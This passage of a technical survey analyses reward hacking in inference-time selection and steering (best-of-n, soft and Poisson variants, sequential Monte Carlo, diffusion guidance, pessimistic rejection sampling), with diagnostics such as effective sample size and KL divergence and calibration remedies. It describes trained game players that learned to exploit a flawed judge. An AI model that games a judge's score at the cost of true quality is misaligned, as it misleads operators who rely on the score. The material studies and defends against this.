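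The degraded player came from a version of best-of-n. The author took 12 games for each of 120 words, kept the three with the highest total points, and trained the model on them. Longer games collect more points, so the selected games were often slow ones, and the trained player got worse even by the judge's average score per turn. The estimate from the logs predicted this fall accurately (0.365 against an actual 0.355). An operator would have rejected this player because of its score rather than its effective sample size.

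The next test compared HL5 with a benign player whose weights had nearly the same variance, to see whether any of six diagnostics measured more than distance. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic had to track the gap between score and true quality clearly more closely than it tracked the variance. None did, though effective sample size came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 against the required 0.50. Even a pass would have meant little, because the estimate of HL5's gap used the same nearly worthless weights.

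Effective sample size did separate HL5 from the matched player perfectly across 20 subsets of the logs, but hacking isn't needed to explain this. The formula depends only on the mean and variance of the weights, so players with nearly equal variance can differ much in effective sample size only if their mean weights differ. Importance weights should average 1. Effective sample size is at least the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight, and HL5's largest weight was about 64, so its weights must have averaged less than about 0.32. The logs contained hardly any games of the kind HL5 usually plays.

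### Why the floor share may not carry over

The floor share looks like a better warning sign in the table. It was at most 5% for the players the author counts as benign and at least 12% for the degraded player and the hackers. The author calls this a candidate pattern, not a detector, and says nobody has yet tested it on a benign player with unusual habits.

The reclassified player nearly fits that case. It first met the author's test for hacking, but in two repetitions with a fairer comparison its true quality was almost unchanged (−0.002 and +0.002). Its floor share is 12%, the same as the degraded player's, so the measure would have flagged a player that did no harm.

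The way the hackers learned also makes a high floor share likely. They imitated a script that deducted points from any word that might be the solution, because solving the puzzle would end the game. A good player prefers those words, so imitating the script meant making guesses that the faithful model avoids. By contrast, a search can exploit a judge's bias toward long answers with ordinary text.

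This matters for best-of-n because every output it returns comes from the generator. If best-of-n were applied to whole games of the faithful model, the effective fraction would be about $(2n-1)/n^2$, which stays above 0.05 up to 39 draws and is below it from 40. The threshold would therefore only limit the number of draws, and the limit would be the same for every judge.

The study also used only one random seed, one half-billion-parameter model and one flawed judge for all the hackers, and no hacker came from a search at inference time. It still shows convincingly that a collapsed effective sample size doesn't prove hacking, because one counterexample is enough, but its evidence that hackers always cause a collapse is much weaker.

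### Collapsed particles

In sequential Monte Carlo, the members of the pool are called particles. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a pool of images can collapse, with nearly all the survivors descending from one particle after repeated resampling. For the prompt "a photo of a yellow bird and a black motorcycle", a pool of four produced four nearly identical pictures.

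This is a failure for someone who wanted four pictures to choose from, but not necessarily for someone who wanted a single good one. Kim and colleagues compared the highest ImageReward score in the pool with the score from best-of-n.

| Pictures generated | Best-of-n | Sequential Monte Carlo, best particle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.739 | 0.692 |
| 8 | 0.948 | 1.015 |
| 64 | 1.346 | 1.438 |

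With two or four particles, copying wasted too much of the pool. With eight or more, the sampler found higher scores than independent draws. These scores come from the judge, so they don't show which pictures were better.

Effective sample size can warn of a collapse only if the operator computes it before resampling evens out the weights. Counting how many of the original particles still have descendants is more reliable.

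Two other methods in the same study show why we can learn little about the judge from uneven weights. *Universal Guidance* follows the gradient of the judge's score at each step. LiDAR, which Kim and colleagues propose, needs no gradient. It quickly generates 50 rough pictures, scores them, and steers the final picture towards the high scorers and away from the low ones. The table gives results for both methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the judge. CLIP and GenEval measure whether a picture matches the request, and HPS predicts human preference.

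| Method | ImageReward (the judge) | CLIP | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.426 |
| Universal Guidance | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.355 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.478 |

Universal Guidance raised the judge's score but lowered the other three measures, which looks like reward hacking. It has no importance weights, so there is no effective sample size to monitor. LiDAR does use weights, and its inverse temperature is 5,000, so a lead of 0.01 in score multiplies a rough picture's weight by $e^{50}$. We can infer from the formula that nearly all the weight is on one of the 50 rough pictures early in generation, when noise hides most of the differences between them. The effective sample size would then be close to 1, yet all four measures improved.

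### Overshooting the target with a perfect judge

A sampler can also miss the tilted distribution even when the scores contain no error. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, proved this for methods that steer a diffusion model while it removes noise. The ideal steering depends on the same average over possible completions as the ideal intermediate score in sequential Monte Carlo. Practical methods estimate that average from a few sampled guesses, which are the particles here.

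With one guess, the method follows the gradient of the score at full strength from the start, as if the guess were certain to be right. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated the effect for a normal base distribution and the score $r(x)=-(x-a)^2$, which is highest at $a$. Let $s$ be the inverse temperature times the variance of the base. The correct tilt moves the mean a fraction $2s/(1+2s)$ of the way to $a$ and divides the variance by $1+2s$. A single guess moves the mean a fraction $\sqrt{\pi s}\,e^{-s}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt s)$ of the way to $a$, where erfi is the imaginary error function, and multiplies the variance by $e^{-2s}$.

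| $s$ | Movement towards $a$, correct tilt | Movement towards $a$, one guess | Remaining variance, correct tilt | Remaining variance, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 91% | 116% | 9.1% | under 0.01% |

From about $s=0.85$, the average output overshoots the best possible one, and the outputs become far too similar. Using more guesses helps very slowly, because the outputs with $k$ guesses differ from those with one by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$.

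Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, by which they mean that the outputs lose fidelity to the base model. It isn't reward hacking in the sense of the score rising while quality falls, because the judge in the example is exact and going past $a$ lowers the score too.

They also propose a correction that requires no extra guesses. *Reward damping* replaces the constant β with one that changes during generation, from time 0 (pure noise) to time 1 (the finished output):

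$$\frac{1}{\beta_t}=\frac{1}{\beta}+2V_t,\qquad \frac{1}{V_t}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the base, and $V_t$ is the variance that the finished output still has at time $t$. With β = 2 and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the steering strength starts at 0.4, reaches 0.67 halfway, and rises to 2 at the end. Damping gives exactly the correct tilt for the score above when the base is normal with equal variance in every direction. For real images, σ is a setting to tune.

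In a test on the image generator FLUX.1-dev, the reward was brightness inside a circle at the top right of a picture of a welder. Undamped steering removed the welder, while damped steering brightened the circle and kept him. Such examples show that damping can help, but not how often. Damping also can't correct a judge that is wrong about finished pictures, since it only makes the sampler better at reaching the target the judge defines.

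The steering methods in this analysis all use the gradient of the score, so they don't work with a black-box judge. Dandapanthula and Boffi give an example in which half of the outputs are good, half are bad, and the score is constant within each group. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so steering has no effect, regardless of the number of guesses. Best-of-n needs no gradient and returns a good output with probability $1-2^{-n}$, but it can produce good outputs more often than intended. If the tilt should produce them 73% of the time, two draws already give 75%, and ten give 99.9%.

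### Which measurement detects which failure

These cases involve three failures that can occur separately, and each needs its own measurement.

| Failure | Measurement that detects it | A case where it occurred without visible harm from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sampling: the outputs don't represent the target | Effective sample size before resampling, number of surviving particles, mean weight where it should be 1 | Four nearly identical pictures |
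| Distance from the base: the search has left the region where anyone tested the judge | KL divergence from the base | AISP at 90.6 nats |
| Judge error: high scores go to bad outputs | True quality of the selected outputs | None, because this failure is the harm |

Overshooting is a sampling failure that may not show up in the weights, because a method that makes only one guess has no weights. Comparing the correct tilt's divergence from the base with that of the steered outputs can reveal it. In the example with $s=2$, a variance of 1, and $a$ two standard deviations from the base mean, the correct tilt is 1.7 nats from the base, and the steered outputs are 4.8 nats away. The second number alone isn't enough to show overshooting, since a stronger tilt could legitimately be that far from the base.

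Labels on the selected outputs are the only direct evidence of judge error, and detecting a small drop in accuracy takes many labels. Suppose half of a chatbot's ordinary answers are correct. An operator needs about 90 labelled answers from the search and 90 from the unmodified chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 45% takes about 1,560 of each.

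An operator can use the KL divergence to decide when to collect those labels. A search such as AISP produces answers in every round, so the operator can store them and label a sample each time the divergence has grown by a set amount. If quality has fallen by then, the operator can go back to an earlier round.

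## Remedies that soften or limit selection

An operator can use labels on selected outputs to detect a drop in quality, and can also use labels in advance to decide how strongly the system should follow the judge. The methods below leave the judge's scores unchanged but reduce their influence on which output is selected.

### What soft selection protects against

Khalaf and colleagues recommend soft best-of-n as a hedge against a judge's errors. At a fixed temperature, drawing more answers brings the result closer to the tilted distribution but never beyond it, which limits how strongly the method selects. With ordinary best-of-n, selection keeps getting stronger with every extra draw.

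The protection depends on how large the undeserved scores are. The earlier judge with one blind spot overrates one answer in 1,000, and these answers have a true quality of −3. For this judge, the table shows the average true quality of the answer selected from 1,000 draws.

| Rule | No flawed answers | Flawed answers score 5 | Flawed answers score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
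| Soft, temperature 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −1.4 |

When the judge gives flawed answers a 5, the soft rule returns one only about 8% of the time. When the judge gives them a 10, their exponential weight is so large that the soft rule picks a flawed answer almost every time the pool contains one. The first column shows that the soft rule also gives up about two thirds of the benefit of a good judge.

Khalaf and colleagues avoid the problem in the last column by converting scores to percentiles. An answer at percentile $u$ then gets the weight $e^{\lambda u}$, where λ is the inverse temperature. Since no percentile exceeds 1, selection makes an answer at most about λ times as likely when λ is about 5 or more. At λ = 10, a flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 appears in at most about 1% of the selected answers, however high the flawed answers' raw scores are.

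### Finding where more selection stops paying

To choose λ, or the number of draws, Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune.

1. Collect answers from the generator, with the judge's score and the true quality of each.
2. Convert the scores to percentiles.
3. For a given setting, estimate how fast expected true quality changes as selection gets stronger.
4. Search for the setting at which this rate is zero. For best-of-n, round it to a whole number.

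For best-of-n, the rate is the covariance between quality and $\log u$ among winners, as derived earlier. For soft best-of-n, let $p_i$ be the chance of picking answer $i$ from a particular pool, and $\bar u$ the average percentile weighted by these chances. Raising λ slightly changes $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(u_i-\bar u)$, so answers above the average gain probability and the others lose it. With $q_i$ for true quality, the pool's expected quality changes at the rate

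$$\sum_i p_i\,(u_i-\bar u)\,q_i.$$

This is the covariance between true quality and score percentile within the pool. If it is positive, the higher-ranked answers among those the rule tends to pick are also better, and stronger selection helps. If it is negative, stronger selection hurts. The best λ makes the covariance zero on average over many pools. The paper's main text gives a shorter condition, zero covariance over all selected answers, but that also counts differences between pools, which λ can't change. The exact condition is in the appendix, and the two agree for large pools because all large pools are similar.

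Suppose an operator labels 10,000 stored answers and finds these averages:

| Percentile of the judge's score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 4 |
| 50 to 90 | 6 |
| 90 to 99 | 8 |
| Above 99 | 2 |

For soft selection from a very large pool, the labels imply the following.

| λ | Expected true quality | Covariance of quality and percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.14 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 6.35 | 0.13 |
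| 13.6 | 6.72 | 0 |
| 50 | 5.63 | −0.035 |
| 100 | 4.21 | −0.022 |

The operator should therefore set λ to about 13.6. But ordinary best-of-n reaches 6.76 with only 13 draws, so a well-chosen n does as well here as a well-chosen λ, without needing a large pool. Soft selection is more useful when the pool is already large for another reason, or when n might not stay small.

The same labels in the example also show that answers scoring above the 99th percentile are bad. Discarding those answers and taking the highest-scoring of the rest would give a quality of nearly 8 with 50 draws. Soft selection can't exclude the top answers this way, because with a positive λ it always gives a higher-scoring answer more weight than a lower-scoring one.

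Khalaf and colleagues justify searching for a zero with their theorem that quality changes direction at most once, but the theorem is false as stated. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover soft best-of-n, where they also ran into numerical instability. Even when there is only one turning point, the zero may be the worst setting instead of the best. For the earlier judge that ranked right answers in the bottom half and the top 1%, the zero is at about six draws, where the chance of returning a right answer is only 7%. Calculating expected quality over the whole range of settings avoids this mistake and needs no extra labels.

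### The cost of calibration

The main drawback is the number of labels needed. In the example, the location of the peak depends on the top 1% of the ranking, and a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of including none from that group. If it includes none, the operator would see quality rise steadily with the score and conclude that more selection is always better.

Khalaf and colleagues reply that calibration happens only once, so the labels could come from a stronger reward model or a language-model grader that is too expensive for everyday use. This makes calibration affordable, but the stronger judge may make the same errors as the everyday one. The calibration also applies only to the generator, judge and kind of request used to collect the labels.

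### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings, the pool size and λ. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce *best-of-Poisson*, which has only one.

1. Draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with mean μ.
2. Add 1, so that the pool is never empty.
3. Draw that many answers and return the one with the highest score.

The winner's percentile is below $u$ only if all the draws are. The guaranteed draw is below $u$ with probability $u$, and the Poisson draws all are with probability $e^{-\mu(1-u)}$. Multiplying these and differentiating gives the density

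$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}.$$

The exponential factor has the same shape as a tilt, and the resulting distribution is very close to a tilted one. When scores are uniformly distributed and the two distributions have the same average score, Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base exceeds the tilted distribution's by at most 0.007 nats. Because the average scores match, this difference is also the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson from the tilted distribution.

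The improvement over best-of-n is small, however. The same calculation for best-of-n gives a gap of at most about 0.023 nats, at three draws. In the calibration example, best-of-Poisson peaks at a quality of 6.72 with an average of 13.5 draws, about the same as the other two methods. Its practical advantage is that μ, unlike n, doesn't have to be a whole number, which matters mainly when the best n is very small. Its drawback is that the amount of computation varies from one request to the next.

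Best-of-Poisson also assumes that scores are uniform. Converting scores to percentiles always makes them uniform, but the method then approximates a tilt by percentile, while reinforcement learning from human feedback normally tilts by raw score. Best-of-Poisson is therefore a less exact substitute for it than Khalaf and colleagues suggest. If raw scores are normally distributed, best-of-Poisson with an average of 27 draws raises the score by about two standard deviations at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, while the raw-score tilt achieves the same gain at 2.0 nats.

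### Two tests of hedging

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a flaw into the judge. They used Pythia, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, to write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and treated a reward model's scores as true quality. The judge gave the same scores, except that it reversed the order of the top 20%, 15%, 10% or 5% of summaries, depending on the test.

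Quality under best-of-n and best-of-Poisson rose and then fell. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at its best λ outperformed best-of-n by about 10% at around 50 draws or more. According to the appendix, the plotted measure is the chance that the selected summary beats a random one by at least 10% in true score, so the improvement is apparently in that chance and not in quality itself.

Reversing the order of the top 5% is a mild flaw, because the judge's top-ranked summary is still better than about 95% of the others. The comparison also favours hedging, because λ was tuned but n, the number of draws for best-of-n, was not. An operator with the labels to tune λ could have used them to choose a smaller n.

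In the second experiment, the judges' flaws came from training. A reward model called AlpacaRM provided the true scores, and Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller Pythia models as judges on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons. They trained one version on clean labels and another with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each judge scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests.

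Reward hacking was more pronounced with the noisy labels and with fewer training comparisons. Where it occurred, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak quality as the other two methods and then stayed almost level as the pool grew. With some judges, quality fell from the first extra draw, so the best setting was to ignore the judge (λ = 0, or a single draw). With a few judges, quality fell or stayed flat and then rose suddenly at large pool sizes.

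The result supports the main claim for softening, that it makes an oversized pool much less harmful, but it does not show that softening beats stopping at the right n. The experiment also had about 10 million true scores available, and the paper describes no separate test data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the calibration works with a few hundred labels.

### Combining several scores

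Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calibrate more than one number. They work at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), and their method adds the generator's own probabilities to the judge's score. With one judge, the target distribution is

$$Q(y)\propto P(y)^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary tilted distribution. A larger α favours answers to which the generator assigns high probability, and an α of 0 ignores those probabilities. A negative β favours answers that the judge scores low, which helps if the judge is wrong more often than chance.

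The general version has $m$ scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$ with weights $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m$. Each score is either a reward model's rating or the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the answer. The first score belongs to the generator. From a pool of n answers, the method picks answer $j$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\omega_i\,s_i(y_j)-s_1(y_j)\right).$$

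The subtraction is necessary because the answers come from the generator, so likely answers are already common in the pool. Suppose the method chooses between two answers, one with generator probability 0.02 and score 7, and the other with generator probability 0.01 and score 8. With β = 0.5 and α = 1, it picks the first 38% of the time. With α = 2, the first answer's weight doubles relative to the second's, and the method picks it 55% of the time.

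The calibration takes a set of requests with known right answers, draws a pool of answers for each, and records the scores. It starts with every weight at 1 and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most increases the expected true quality of the selected answers. An optional penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit. The method only needs gradients with respect to the weights, so the judges can be black boxes. However, it also needs log-probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. For fixed weights, the theoretical guarantee is the same as for soft best-of-n, but it does not ensure that the weights will suit new requests.

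In the first test, models answered multiple-choice science questions about pictures with help from an artificial judge whose accuracy the experimenters could set. The experimenters calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 63.4% of the time without the judge. Following the judge alone gave exactly the judge's accuracy, so a bad judge was very harmful. The calibrated combination of model and judge generally did better than either alone. When the judge was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing here, calibration made β negative and turned the judge's mistakes into useful evidence. Wang and colleagues note that HedgeTune is essentially the special case where α is fixed at 1 and β cannot be negative, so it can only ignore such a judge.

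This judge made errors at the same rate whatever score it gave. A judge that is reliable except at its highest scores would be harder to correct, because the same weight applies to all its scores.

The second test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers to each question, and all four scored each answer by its average log-probability per token. Calibration again used 200 questions, leaving 1,119 for testing. The table shows accuracy averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200. The best-of-n column uses whichever single score or plain sum of scores worked best.

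| Generator | Single answer | Best-of-n | Calibrated, random choice | Calibrated, highest combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Calibration improved on best-of-n by about 3 percentage points for the two weakest generators and did nothing for the strongest. In every row, taking the highest combined score beat choosing at random in proportion to the weights. This supports the objection that softening discards good information, because once the combined score was good enough, choosing at random made the results worse.

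The practical benefit is less clear than the table suggests. For Gemma's answers, calibration gave Phi's score a weight of 33.9 and Gemma's own a weight of almost zero, so the method mostly used Phi to grade Gemma. An operator with access to Phi could instead ask it for one answer, which is right 81.5% of the time. That would also take less computation than having Phi score a large pool.

Wang and colleagues also tried setting the weights without optimisation, using the average and covariance of the differences in scores between right and wrong answers. This worked about as well as the calibrated combination for Qwen3 and Phi, but for Gemma one version of the method scored 43.4%, slightly less than a single answer did.

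Their theory explains why adding more judges may help very little when the judges' errors are correlated. Suppose each judge's evidence for the right answer over the wrong one is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. One judge then picks the right answer 69% of the time, and ten independent judges together pick it 94% of the time. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten judges reach only 75%, and no number of judges can exceed 76%.

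### Tempered sequential Monte Carlo

Diffusion models allow a different kind of softening, in which the judge's influence grows during generation. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, do this with sequential Monte Carlo. For an unfinished picture $x_t$, the target is

$$\pi_t(x_t)\propto p_t(x_t)\,e^{\kappa_t\,\beta\,r(\hat x_0(x_t))}.$$

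Here $p_t$ is the base model's distribution at that noise level, and $\hat x_0(x_t)$ is the network's current estimate of the finished picture. The factor $\kappa_t$ rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, which researchers call *tempering*. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explains that random noise already follows the target exactly at the start, so all particles begin with equal weights.

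Starting gently helps because the judge's early scores are unreliable while the guess at the finished picture is still blurry. Small steps also keep the weights more even, as in the earlier adaptive search. In that search, reaching an inverse temperature of 3 in ten equal steps would leave 1,000 samples with an effective sample size of 914 at every step, compared with 0.12 for a single step. Ou and colleagues use the same kind of schedule for models that generate tokens, and say that it makes sampling more stable.

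Tempering does not change the final target, which is still the full tilted distribution. The method is guaranteed to converge to that distribution as the number of particles grows, but this guarantee doesn't cover true quality. What limits reward hacking is β, which someone still has to choose, and keeping the base model in the target.

The claim in the title rests on comparisons with fine-tuning. According to the abstract, the method reached similar or higher target scores while preserving diversity and "cross-reward generalization", meaning that the pictures also did well on scores other than the one used for steering. Those other scores can still share the first one's errors. The conference slides by Kim, Kim and Park list low diversity as a sign of over-optimisation, but the claim that the method preserves diversity is relative to fine-tuning. *VASR* (2026) reports that diversity collapses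 in existing sequential Monte Carlo methods, and offers a resampling method to reduce the collapse.

At each step, the proposal uses the gradient of the judge's score to shift the picture towards a higher score, and the importance weights correct for the shift. The standard version therefore doesn't work with a black-box judge. The abstract also reports an application to black-box optimisation, but a gradient-based proposal would need a differentiable substitute for the judge there. A sampler can avoid gradients by using the base model as its proposal and relying on weighting and resampling alone, but its weights will be more uneven.

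*SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used damaged photographs to compare following a judge's gradient with resampling. A diffusion model restored each photograph so that a classifier could recognise it, and the judge was the classifier's own confidence. The classifier was right 31.07% of the time without a judge, 31.00% when the sampler followed the judge's gradient, and 31.57% when it resampled four particles. These differences are small enough to be chance. A judge given the correct label raised accuracy to 33.45%, so the quality of the judge mattered more than how the sampler used it.

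### One setting for all requests

All of these methods choose one strength of selection for a whole set of requests, although a judge may be reliable on some and easy to exploit on others. Suppose half of all requests are like the calibration example, where answers in the top 1% have a quality of 2, and the other half differ only in that their top 1% of answers have a quality of 9.

| Number of draws | Quality, reliable half | Quality, flawed half | Average |
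|---|---|---|---|
| 13 for all requests | 7.61 | 6.76 | 7.19 |
| 22 for all requests | 8.00 | 6.61 | 7.31 |
| 100 for all requests | 8.63 | 4.20 | 6.42 |
| 100 for the reliable half, 13 for the flawed half | 8.63 | 6.76 | 7.70 |

The best single setting, 22 draws, is too few for half of the requests and too many for the other half. Separate settings do better, but the operator has to recognise the two kinds of request in advance and collect enough labels for each.

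Khalaf and colleagues did not test this, since one of their experiments used a single request and the other averaged over 800. They answer the broader complaint about softening by noting that calibration can also recommend strong selection when the judge is reliable enough, but that recommendation is based on the average request. Wang and colleagues point out that an operator can easily recalibrate the weights when the goal or the judge's failures change. Recalibrating helps with changes over time but not with differences between requests.

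Some evidence suggests that a varying setting can outperform a fixed one. *VGAS* (2026) steered diffusion models for discrete data with either a fixed temperature or one that adapts during sampling. The adaptive version did better on both the judge's score and a held-out measure at every strength over a hundredfold range. However, the held-out measure was highest at an intermediate strength, so adaptation did not remove the need to choose one. Adapting the temperature only to the judge's scores also provides no way to tell whether the judge is right about a request or confidently wrong.

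## Remedies that discount doubtful scores

Operators usually check a judge on ordinary outputs, so they know little about its errors on the rare outputs that a large search selects. To account for this, some pessimistic methods limit how far selection can raise an output's probability above what the generator gave it. Others lower the score of an output that looks unfamiliar or that several judges disagree about.

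### Regret and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much quality a selection method must lose because its judge is imperfect. They compare the method with a better policy $Q$, which can be any other distribution over answers to the same request. The method's *regret* is the expected true quality of $Q$'s answers minus that of the method's answers.

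The regret depends on two numbers. One is the judge's typical error ε, the root mean square of the difference between score and true quality over the generator's ordinary answers. The other is the *coverage coefficient* of the better policy,

$$C(Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the ratio of the policy's probability of giving an answer to the generator's, averaged over the policy's own answers. A high coefficient means poor coverage. A policy that picks uniformly from the best tenth of the generator's answers has a coefficient of 10. Since $C$ equals $1+\chi^2$, its reciprocal is the effective fraction of a pool of the generator's answers, so 1,000 audited answers from that pool count as 100 when assessing this policy.

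The coefficient matters because it limits how much the judge's errors can grow under selection. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with $r$ for the score and $q$ for true quality,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q|r-q|=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{Q}{P}\,|r-q|\right]\le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(Q)}.$$

If the judge is typically off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, its average error on a policy's answers is at most 0.1 when $C$ is 4, but can reach 0.5 when $C$ is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that this loss is partly unavoidable. For any method and any attainable $C$ of at least 16, the method's regret is at least $\varepsilon\sqrt C/4$ for some judge and task.

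### When best-of-n falls short

Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times likelier, so its own coefficient is at most n, and the judge's average error on the winners is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. This allowance for error grows with every extra draw. Too few draws cause a different loss, because the pool may not contain the answers that the better policy would give. At most a share $C/n$ of the policy's answers can be more than n times likelier than under the generator, and these are the ones that n draws will probably miss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most

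$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

With $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this expression falls from 0.43 for 10 draws to a minimum of 0.14 for 86, then rises to 0.32 for 1,000. The minimum is seven times $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, which is 0.02. At 10,000 draws the expression reaches 1, the width of the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing.

Huang and colleagues show that the gap is real by constructing cases in which best-of-n does this badly for every n. With the best n, its regret shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the ideal regret shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Drawing more answers makes finding a good one more likely but also increases exposure to the judge's errors, and no single n handles both well.

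These are worst cases. With the earlier judge, whose random errors were normally distributed, selections kept improving however large n became. The gap also disappears when answers are either right or wrong. The best policy then picks uniformly among the right answers, which makes each one more likely by the same factor, and a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the ideal.

### Chi-squared pessimism

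The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting for each job. The number of draws determines how thoroughly it searches, and a penalty γ determines how far selection may move from the generator. It aims for the distribution that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\frac{\gamma}{2}\bigl(C(Q)-1\bigr).$$

Because $1/C$ is the effective fraction, this charges a selection rule for reducing the number of ordinary checks that still apply to its outputs. The solution gives each answer the weight

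$$w(x)=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{r(x)-c}{\gamma}\right),$$

where the cutoff $c$ makes the average weight over the generator's answers equal to 1. Answers that score below the cutoff never come out. Above it, the weight rises in a straight line, unlike the exponential weights of soft best-of-n.

The algorithm draws from this distribution by rejection sampling.

1. Draw n answers and get their scores.
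2. Find the cutoff $c$ at which the weights of these answers average 1.
3. Go through a set of answers one at a time. Accept an answer that scores $r$ with probability $(r-c)/(r_{\max}-c)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score the judge can give, and reject it if $r$ is below $c$.
4. Return the first accepted answer.

Suppose a chatbot writes four answers equally often, and the judge gives them 8, 7, 5 and 2 out of 10. With γ = 2, the cutoff is 4.

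| Answer | Score | Weight | Chance of acceptance when drawn | Share of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2.0 | 67% | 50% |
| B | 7 | 1.5 | 50% | 37.5% |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 17% | 12.5% |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The average score is 7.25, compared with 5.5 without selection and 8 for always returning A. The coverage coefficient is 1.625, so 1,000 audited answers have an effective sample size of about 615. Always returning A raises the coefficient to 4 and reduces the effective sample size to 250.

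If the judge's typical error is 2 points, the inequality above guarantees an average true quality of at least 4.7 for the pessimistic rule and 4.0 for always returning A. If the error is 1 point, the two guarantees are almost equal, at about 6.0, and a smaller penalty would be better. The right γ therefore depends on the judge's accuracy.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that earns a 10. Its weight is 3, so the pessimistic rule returns such an answer about 0.3% of the time, however many answers the chatbot writes. Best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. Tilting at a temperature of 2, which gives almost the same average score as the pessimistic rule, returns one about 0.6% of the time.

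The proof that the method works takes only a few lines. For any positive γ,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt C\;\le\;\frac{\gamma C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\gamma}.$$

The penalty therefore covers the judge's possible overestimation, apart from a constant, and maximising the penalised score maximises a guaranteed minimum of true quality. Comparing the result with the better policy gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C}+\frac{\gamma C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\gamma},$$

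where $C$ is now the better policy's coefficient. With $\gamma=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ the right-hand side is $2\varepsilon\sqrt C$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. In the earlier example with $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is 0.04.

This guarantee holds for any sufficiently large number of draws, and Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic". The name is slightly too strong because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, true quality can still fall as n grows if it started above the guaranteed level. The best γ depends on ε and $C$, which an operator doesn't know.

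Rejection sampling can take many draws. On average the algorithm accepts a share $\gamma/(r_{\max}-c)$ of its draws, which is one in three in the example. With γ = 0.1 and a cutoff of 5, it accepts one in 50, and 50 draws contain no accepted answer 36% of the time. When no answer is accepted, the algorithm as written returns an ordinary unselected answer, but the experiments returned the best-of-n winner. Sampling with exponential weights this way would take far more draws. If the judge's scale is ten times the penalty, an exponential weight can reach about 22,000, while the straight-line weight never exceeds 11.

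### What the pessimism experiments found

Huang and colleagues stored 20,000 answers from several small chatbots to each question and tested four reward models as judges. With the OASST judge on GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy rose and then levelled off. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a single answer for the chatbot Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 draws.

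| Task | Method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | Pessimism | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | Best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
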